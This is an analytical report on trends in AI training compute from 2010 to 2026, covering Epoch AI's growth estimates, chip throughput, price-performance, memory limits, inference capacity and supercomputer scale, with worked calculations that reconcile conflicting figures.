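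The paper also tests lower thresholds. At 0.6, the large-scale group grows from 20 models to 26, and its doubling time changes from 10.3 months to 10.7. At 0.54, it has 32 models and a doubling time of 11.6 months. These figures differ slightly from the main result because the group has 16, 19 or 20 members in different tables of the paper. The tests suggest that the growth rate doesn't depend much on the threshold, but they can't establish that two groups exist, since any threshold will cut off the top of a scattered cloud of points.

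Better evidence comes from the models that set a new record for training compute. The trend line for the records of 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the line for 2016 to 2022 begins at about 4 × 10^21. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two most extreme Go programs, the later line begins at about 10^21, still some 300 times above the end of the earlier one. Each line is based on only seven to nine records, however, and the authors warn against reading much into trends in records, which a few expensive projects can dominate.

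A jump in what companies would pay for a few flagship projects is a plausible reason for the jump in compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimated costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates are rough and not very consistent with one another, since GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero but has a much lower estimated cost. In a summary of the study, co-author Lennart Heim adds that companies trained every record-setting model from 2015 onwards.

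It is much less certain that training compute then grew more slowly for large-scale models than for the rest. The interval for their doubling time, 7.7 to 17.1 months, overlaps with the interval for regular-scale models, 4.3 to 9.0 months. The slower pace could be noise, according to the paper.

On Epoch AI's website, Sevilla and colleagues call the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions of our paper" and put the training compute of the large models at 100 to 1,000 times that of the others. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 100 times. Judging by the paper's fitted lines, both ranges could be right for different years. At the start of 2016, the large-scale line is at 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the regular-scale line at 3 × 10^18, a gap of about 1,300 times. By 2022, the lines are at 6 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22, a gap of 30 times. If both groups had kept growing at those rates,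 the smaller models would have caught up a few years later, ending the third era.

### Ten billion or 17 million

The same web summary states that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, with a doubling time of five to six months. These two figures don't match. Twelve years at six months per doubling is 24 doublings:

2^24 ≈ 17 million

Even at five months the total is only about 470 million. For a rise of 10 billion, which is 33.2 doublings, compute would have had to double every 4.3 months:

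144 months / 33.2 ≈ 4.3 months

Heim's summary has a third number, a rise of 55 million over 12 years, next to a doubling time of six months. Here the difference comes from rounding. The fitted doubling time for all models since 2010 was 5.6 months, and

2^(144 / 5.6) ≈ 55 million

So rounding 5.6 months up to six reduces the total by more than two thirds, from 55 million to 17 million.

Ten billion is about 180 times more than 55 million, and rounding can't explain that. The likely reason is that the larger figure compares individual models, while the smaller one follows the fitted line. A fitted line passes through the middle of the points, so the rise along it is the growth of a typical model. Dividing the largest model of the last year by a small model of the first year gives a different quantity:

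ratio of extremes = growth along the line × distance of the last model above the line × distance of the first model below it

The summary doesn't name the models behind its figure, but a comparison between a 2010 model below the trend line and a 2022 model above it could explain most of the gap. The line for all models runs from 10^15 FLOP in 2010 to 6 × 10^22 in 2022. The record models of 2022 used about 10^24 FLOP, roughly 17 times more than the end of the line. If the comparison started with a model at 10^14 FLOP, ten times below the start of the line, the combined difference would be a factor of about 170, which is nearly all of the gap.

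The 55-million-fold increase is the better measure of how training compute grew across the field. The 10-billion-fold figure compares a large model from 2022 with a small one from 2010, so it doesn't give a reliable growth rate. OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure also compares two models, but AlexNet was large for its time, so the comparison is less lopsided. In contrast, Heim notes that the world's fastest supercomputer became only about 245 times faster from 2010 to 2022.

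### How Epoch AI replaced the third era

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 for the deep learning years of the earlier study. Compute for these models grew 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×, so the main trend had held. For the period after February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4× a year, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.5× to 11.8×.

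Epoch AI dropped the separate class of large-scale models and instead counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This rule is easier to defend than the Z-score. Under the Z-score rule, a model's status depended on what other developers released in the two years after it, and adding a batch of small models to the database could move a medium-sized one into the large-scale group. The number ten is arbitrary, but the choice makes little difference, since frontier compute grew between 5.15× and 5.44× a year with any cutoff from 5 to 20.

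In the 2022 study, training compute for large-scale models grew 2.3× a year, more slowly than for other models. Under the new definition, compute for frontier models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, faster than for notable models in general. The definition accounts for only part of the difference, because the years also differ. When Epoch AI applied the old rule to the new data for the same 14 years, it got 3.7× a year.

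Epoch AI then tested whether the frontier had grown at a constant rate. It compared a straight line on the logarithmic chart with a line that bends once, a line that breaks and restarts at a different level, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. It scored each with a standard statistical measure of fit that penalises complexity. For notable models as a whole, no alternative scored reliably better than the straight line. For the frontier, the line with a bend and the line with a break both scored better than the straight line in all 1,000 resamples, and both placed the change at around 2018.

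How fast the frontier has grown since then depends on which of the two one prefers, and on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Shape of the trend | Growth per year without the two Go programs (90% interval) | Growth per year with them (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bends in 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Breaks in 2018 and restarts | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) |

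Epoch AI's main figure for recent frontier models is the 4.2× in the top left. Over five years, the highest of these four rates produces a total about six times as large as the lowest.

Epoch AI left out the Go programs because these programs used most of their compute to simulate games that produced data to learn from, which made them unlike other models. That was fair in 2024 but would be harder to defend now, because reinforcement learning on reasoning models also uses much of its compute to generate attempts to learn from.

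Sevilla and colleagues saw a new group of models emerge around 2016, whose training compute started far above that of other models and grew more slowly. In its newer account, Epoch AI sees one frontier, which grew faster than the rest of the field until about 2018 and has kept roughly the same pace as the field since. The frontier may have grown faster at first because early deep learning used far less hardware than was available and could catch up quickly, but Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. The newer account needs fewer assumptions and doesn't depend on sorting models by eye. It doesn't rule out a jump, though, because a trend line with a jump fits the frontier about as well as a continuous one that changes slope.

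Language models also caught up with the frontier. They started well below the largest game-playing and image models, and the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0× a year (3.1× to 7.3×) in about mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. Like OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, the 9.5× rate is a poor guide to the future because it measures a group that was catching up, and growth slowed once the group reached the frontier.

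Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rate could have predicted the largest models of 2023. Starting from GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, growth of 4× to 5× a year gives between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had already used Gemini Ultra to work out the rate, so it repeated the check with only the models available by June 2020. The rates were then 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the frontier, which would have put the largest model of December 2023 between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra's estimated compute falls within that range, but the range spans a factor of 15.

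### From 2024 to late 2026

More recent estimates are close to these rates. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows the training compute of notable models growing 4.4× a year since 2010. For frontier language models, defined here as those among the five largest at release, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gives 5× a year, and estimates the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

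Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP. The largest with a published estimate is its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3, well short of the 10,000 times given by the fitted line. Unlike in the earlier comparison, individual models give the smaller number here, presumably because GPT-3 was far larger than most language models of 2020 and the line starts below it.

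The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million hours on H100 chips. It started from what it knew about Grok-3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, using public statements that it calls "often vague". At the H100's 16-bit peak, 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours means a utilisation of 57%, a little above the usual range. The compute estimate would be more plausible if xAI used 8-bit numbers for some of the work. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, only 8% below Grok 4, and that difference is too small to be meaningful when the estimates are this uncertain.

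Grok 4 was already the largest known model on 17 September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about when someone would reach 10^27 FLOP. That threshold is only twice Grok 4's training compute, and at 5× growth a year the frontier should have reached it about five months later. Yet Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in late September 2026.

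Growth at the top may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without releasing enough information for an estimate. The summary may also be out of date, since it lists a data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents as the largest known, while *Trends in AI* lists one more than twice that size. One year without growth would barely change the slope of a line fitted to six years of data, so the 5× rate doesn't show whether growth has slowed. The rate is well supported up to the middle of 2025 and much less so after that.

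OpenAI's models depart from the trend more clearly. OpenAI had scaled up training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep this up. But it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues.

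The argument depends on post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute to about a tenth and get the same performance. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply them at the scale of GPT-4.5. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

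Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5, and its numbers for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, inferred from benchmark scores. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, but adds in a note that the true cost was probably only slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million would pay for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the listed figure. The claim that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of the difference.

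Other leading models besides GPT-5 also fell behind the compute trend. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Both findings can hold because the 5× rate describes the largest training runs, and developers made many of their best models in this period with much smaller ones.

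Some of the compute may be missing only because of how a model's total is defined. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

Epoch AI expected the detour to be short because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon take up a large share of the training budget. After about a year, they would be able to grow it only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction will be hard to check unless someone publishes a better compute estimate for either model than the existing one for GPT-4.5.

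## How fast a single chip has become

Faster chips account for part of the growth in training compute. In 2008, Nvidia's leading chip for scientific computing had a peak throughput of just under 10^12 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, reaches 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in an 8-bit format, almost 5,000 times as much. At 32-bit precision, the gain is about 80-fold. Shorter number formats and circuits built for multiplying matrices account for the remaining factor of 60.

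### What sets peak throughput

Peak throughput is the product of three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The GTX 580, the graphics chip used to train AlexNet, has 512 arithmetic units. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle in FP32, and the clock runs at 1.544 billion cycles per second:

512 × 2 × 1.544 × 10^9 = 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s

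The H100, from 2022, has 16,896 such units and a clock speed of up to 1.98 billion cycles per second:

16,896 × 2 × 1.98 × 10^9 = 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The number of units rose 33-fold between the two chips, but clock speed rose only 28%. This is typical. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found no significant change in clock speed across 42 chips, while the number of arithmetic units doubled every 3.4 years. A faster clock produces more heat, so designers use extra transistors to add units instead.

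Shorter number formats raise the speed because a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up less of the chip than one for 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and introduced with the V100 in 2017, raise it further. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs an instruction and fresh inputs for every step. A matrix unit takes in two small tables of numbers and multiplies them on a single instruction, using each number several times once it has arrived. The H100 has 528 matrix units, and each does 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle at a slightly lower clock speed:

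528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is 15 times the chip's FP32 speed.

The table lists the peak speeds that makers specify for leading chips, in trillions of operations per second. All are dense speeds, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. A dash means that the chip gains no speed from the format or that the maker quotes no speed for it.

| Chip | Year | FP32, ordinary units | 16-bit | 8-bit |
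|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tesla C1060 | 2008 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.58 | – | – |
| Nvidia Tesla K40 | 2013 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21 | – |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2025 | – | 2,300 | 4,600 |

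Nvidia's 2026 platform, Vera Rubin, doesn't fit these columns because its advertised speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second is for a 4-bit format. Nvidia also doesn't state whether the figure is for one chip, or whether it is a dense speed.

The 16-bit column rises sixfold between 2016 and 2017 because the V100 had matrix units, which the P100 lacked. This was a one-time gain. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 18-fold in seven years, doubling about every 1.7 years.

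Most of the B200's 2.3-fold gain over the H100 at 16 bits comes from using twice as much silicon. Chipmaking machines can print a piece of silicon of at most 858 square millimetres, and large AI chips are already close to that limit, so Nvidia built the B200 from two such pieces joined together.

### Splitting one gain into its parts

The P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022 show how much the choice of format matters. The P100's FP32 speed is 10.6 trillion FLOP/s and the H100's 16-bit speed is 989 trillion, which is 93 times as much. This gain has three parts:

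- At equal precision and on ordinary units, speed rose from 10.6 to 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 6.3×.
- Halving the number of bits doubles the speed, which brings the H100 to about 134 trillion.
- Matrix units account for the rest, from 134 to 989 trillion, or 7.4×.

Together, the three factors give a gain of 93× (6.3 × 2 × 7.4). If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is 47×, so the shorter format by itself contributes only a factor of two. But the matrix units work only with shorter formats, so a computation that needs full FP32 precision gains only 6.3×.

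In its 2023 study, Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in lower-precision formats with the same chip's FP32 speed. On average, 16-bit matrix operations were about 8 times as fast, 8-bit ones 13 times and 4-bit ones 18 times. Epoch AI rounds the first figure up to 10 in the study's headline and calls the estimate very speculative in the conclusion. At the usual pace of FP32 progress, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years. Developers can't always use the full gain, because training often needs more precision than running the finished model.

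### What the trend studies found

The 2023 study covers 47 chips used in notable machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Their FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. The 1,948 general graphics chips in a second dataset, from 2006 to 2021, improved at nearly the same pace but were slower, presumably because AI researchers choose the fastest chips available. An earlier study by Su and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.4 years for graphics chips from 2006 to 2017. The 2023 study gives no growth rate for 16-bit matrix operations because only eight chips in the sample supported them.

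Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* used a larger dataset of over 170 chips and found the same rate, with further gains from new number formats and matrix units. Epoch AI's current estimate of 1.6× a year since 2015 is faster, probably because it includes some of those gains and covers only the years when they occurred.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only Nvidia's data-centre chips, from the mid-2000s to 2025. They estimated that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's current figure. Speed in FP64, a format that scientific simulations use but AI rarely does, improved much more slowly.

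| Study | Chips | Format | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Graphics chips, 2006–2017 | Not specified | 2.4 | 1.33× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.3 | 1.35× |
| Epoch AI, current | AI chips since 2015 | Mixed | 1.5 | 1.6× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, mid-2000s to 2025 | FP16 | 1.43 | 1.62× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | FP32 | 1.67 | 1.51× |
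| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | FP64 | 2.05–3.79 | 1.20–1.40× |

The two FP32 estimates are far apart. A doubling time of 1.67 years would have multiplied FP32 speed by about 770 between 2008 and 2024, but the speed of ordinary units rose only about 80-fold. The difference may come from TF32, a 19-bit format that Nvidia offers as a substitute for FP32 and runs on matrix units. The H100 reaches 495 trillion FLOP/s in TF32, about 530 times the C1060's FP32 speed. If Del Sozzo and colleagues counted TF32 as FP32, that would explain most of the gap. For strict FP32, 2.3 years is the safer figure.

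### Chip speed, Moore's law and training compute

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, predicts a 64-fold rise over the 12 years between the GTX 580 and the H100. FP32 speed rose only 42-fold, but the H100's 16-bit speed is 626 times the GTX 580's FP32 speed. AI chips therefore outpaced Moore's law only by using shorter number formats and matrix units. Transistor counts also grew more slowly than Moore's law predicts, doubling every 2.9 years on the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study.

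Training compute grew far more than chip speed by any measure. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP and Grok 4 an estimated 5 × 10^26, a billion times as much. AlexNet's two chips ran for about 264 chip-hours in total, compared with an estimated 246 million for Grok 4. The increase therefore breaks down as follows:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, GTX 580 in FP32 to H100 at 16 bits | 626 | 2.8 |
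| Utilisation, from an assumed 33% to 57% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Chip-hours | 930,000 | 6.0 |
| Total | 1 billion | 9.0 |

Faster chips account for less than a third of the nine orders of magnitude, even with the number formats that give the largest speedup. If AlexNet's developers had used two H100s instead of their two chips and changed nothing else, five and a half days of training would have used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

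The annual growth rates lead to a similar result. If chip speed grows 1.6× a year and training compute 5×, chip speed contributes

ln 1.6 / ln 5 = 29%

of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The other 71% is a factor of about 3.1 each year. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a post from a think tank on AI policy, cites an estimate from Epoch AI that better chips were responsible for about 27% of the growth. The agreement is reassuring, though the two figures aren't fully independent because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

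### Performance per dollar

Chip prices have risen too, but more slowly than chip speed, so a dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI reports that the P100 cost $5,700 on release and the H100 $34,000, six times as much, but that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast, which is close to the 93× above and seems to mix precisions in the same way. With both chips at 16 bits, the H100 is 47 times as fast and does about eight times as much computation per dollar.

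The long-run trends are slower than the 17-fold figure suggests. *Trends in GPU price-performance* examined 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For chips commonly used in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, and for the top chips it was 2.95. The 2023 study of AI chips found 2.1 years, with a wide interval of 1.6 to 2.9. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures fit this picture. They found that release prices doubled about every five years, so 16-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two:

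1 / (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) ≈ 2.0 years

All of these estimates depend on uncertain prices. Large buyers negotiate in private, and Google rents out some of its chips instead of selling them. For chips without a clear release price, the 2023 study started from Google's cloud prices and assumed that 40% was profit.

The choice of format can also change which chip is the best value. At FP32, the best value in that study was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as much computation per dollar as the Radeon. Neither card has the fast links that a large training run needs, so neither is a good substitute for data-centre chips, despite the low price per FLOP.

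Epoch AI also measures how much performance buyers get for the average dollar they spend on AI chips each quarter. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B200, grew to a majority of new spending. The measure changes when buyers switch to a new generation rather than when the manufacturer releases it. One such switch is too little evidence for a lasting trend of 49% a year, especially since the longer studies found growth of about 27% to 40%.

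### Performance per watt

The 2023 study estimates that energy efficiency at FP32 has doubled every 3.0 years, with a tenfold gain taking 9 to 11 years. It calculates efficiency by dividing peak speed by thermal design power. Thermal design power is the amount of heat a chip's cooling system has to remove, and it only approximates the electricity the chip uses.

Estimates that include shorter formats are higher. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years, or about a 30-fold gain in a decade. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. The overview's two figures don't match, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. In the overview's own example, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt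 as the A100, which came out four years earlier. That is an improvement of roughly 32% a year, which falls between the two rates.

Chips have still become hungrier, because speed has grown faster than efficiency. A single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

### Memory and the links between chips

Waiting for data has become a bigger problem as chips have got faster, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. In the 2023 study, memory capacity and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units, both doubled about every four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 3.3 to 3.4 years.

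Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. The GTX 580 could fetch 192 billion bytes per second and needed about 8 operations per byte. The H100 fetches about 3.3 trillion bytes per second and needs about 300 operations per byte for 16-bit arithmetic.

Running a language model for one user falls far short of a chip's peak speed. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 60 billion bytes, and the chip has to read all of them to generate one token. On an H100, the reading takes about 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the peak FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster at this task.

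Operators get around the problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. Training gets the same benefit because it processes examples in large batches. Shorter number formats also help, because a number with half the bits takes half as long to fetch.

Serving many users at once works less well with long contexts. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip stores intermediate results for every token in a user's session. These stored results, called the KV cache, are different for each user, so users can't share them as they share the model's parameters. When the caches fill the memory, the chip can't serve more users at once, however fast it calculates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips, notes that long agent sessions force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory or to other machines.

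Large models also have to be split across several chips, so the speed of the links between chips becomes another limit. PCIe, the standard link inside computers, became only four times faster between 2011 and 2023, going from 32 billion to 128 billion bytes per second. Nvidia's link, NVLink, carries 900 billion bytes per second on the H100, about a quarter of the speed of the chip's memory. NVLink joins eight chips at full speed in a standard H100 server, but traffic beyond a group of servers has to use slower networks.

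### Capacity for agentic inference

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload behind the index. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The estimate depends on the chip's speed in low-precision number formats, the size and bandwidth of its memory, and its links to other chips.

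On this workload, a GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The difference in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Both totals include the growth in the number of chips, so neither is a growth rate for a single chip. Capacity for agentic inference per unit of peak compute, which is more relevant here, rose by about 1.8×. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of all peak compute but 73% of the capacity for agentic inference.

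The index is a calculation, so real performance can be lower. It doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted load. If the index overestimates every chip by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected. If it overestimates only the GB300 and its close relative the B300, which make up 47% of the 2026 total and presumably very little of the 2025 total, growth falls from 4.6× to about 3.5×. That is still well above the 2.6× growth in peak compute, so inference capacity probably did grow faster, though the size of the gap is less certain.

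The result also depends on the choice of workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much memory and bandwidth they need for each unit of computation. A context of 262,000 tokens favours chips with a lot of memory. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can support at a required speed, uses requests that average about 27,000 tokens. On that benchmark, NVIDIA claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H200. This can't confirm the eightfold figure, because it is a manufacturer's best case for one model and one speed requirement, and it measures agents per megawatt instead of per chip.

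Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agentic inference as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The next hardware step is also smaller. Nvidia's VR200, from the Vera Rubin platform, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 by the index.

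## More chips, longer runs and larger budgets

Faster chips account for less than a third of the growth in training compute. Developers got most of the rest by running more chips at once and for longer. Both cost money, so the budgets for the largest training runs have grown steeply too.

### Splitting the growth into factors

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak throughput, utilisation and training time, so the yearly growth factors of these four quantities should multiply to give the growth factor of training compute. Epoch AI estimated three of the four for models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at release.

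| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Product of these three medians | 3.65× | – |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The product of the three growth rates is too low, and the gap of 14% a year compounds to a factor of 2.2 over six years. The cause is missing data. Some developers disclose the number of chips but not the training time, and others do the reverse, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×.

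Missing data explains the gap between the product in the table and the total better than utilisation does, because for models with complete data the product reaches the total without utilisation. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose about 1.1× a year. Including it would raise the product in the table to 4.0× and almost close the gap.

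On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models, longer training for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Among the five largest models, extra chips account for 48%.

### Longer training runs

Epoch AI has a lower estimate for training time in frontier language models, 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. It comes from 38 models that were among the five largest at release. Training compute for such models grew 5× a year, so longer runs contributed

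ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 21%

of the growth. Yet Epoch AI also credits training time with about a third of the growth since 2018. The third comes from the older analysis in the table, in which training time grew faster and the total grew more slowly:

ln 1.53 / ln 3.65 = 33%

The two differences matter about equally. If training time grew 1.53× and total compute grew 5×, longer training would account for 26% of the growth. For language models since 2020, a fifth is the better figure.

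Training time can't keep growing at this rate, because a developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and algorithms of the day it started. Suppose a developer wants a model finished by a fixed date and has to choose the length of the run, L. A later start leaves less time, but the developer can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate r, the value of the run is proportional to

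L × e^(−rL)

which is highest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×:

r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year

L = 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

This is the source of the rule that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by the same date if it started later. The 90% interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is this wide largely because algorithmic efficiency could be improving by anything from 2× to 6× a year. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

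Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate, may have taken much less than nine months. Its estimated 246 million chip-hours would have taken about 51 days on 200,000 H100s, the number of chips in xAI's Colossus data centre in March 2025. If training time stops growing and no other source of growth replaces it, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

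### The largest machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus with chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, then extended the trends forward from Colossus, the leading system in March 2025.

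| Quantity | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0× | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Total speed rose because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Power grew more slowly than total speed because computation per watt improved 1.34× a year.

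The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The growth rate also depends on the starting year. Summit, an American government machine that led the ranking in January 2019, was far above the later trend line. Colossus, the leader six years later, was 57 times as fast, which is growth of only 1.9× a year. Pilz and colleagues left systems from before 2019 out of the fit because their data on them were too sparse. Those systems mostly did scientific work, so the 2.5× rate is probably more relevant to AI training.

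Companies do nearly all the large training runs, and the speed of their systems grew 3.0× a year when each chip is rated in its fastest number format. Multiplying this by the 1.4× annual growth in training time gives 4.2× a year, which agrees with the growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Developers could therefore have trained larger models than they did.

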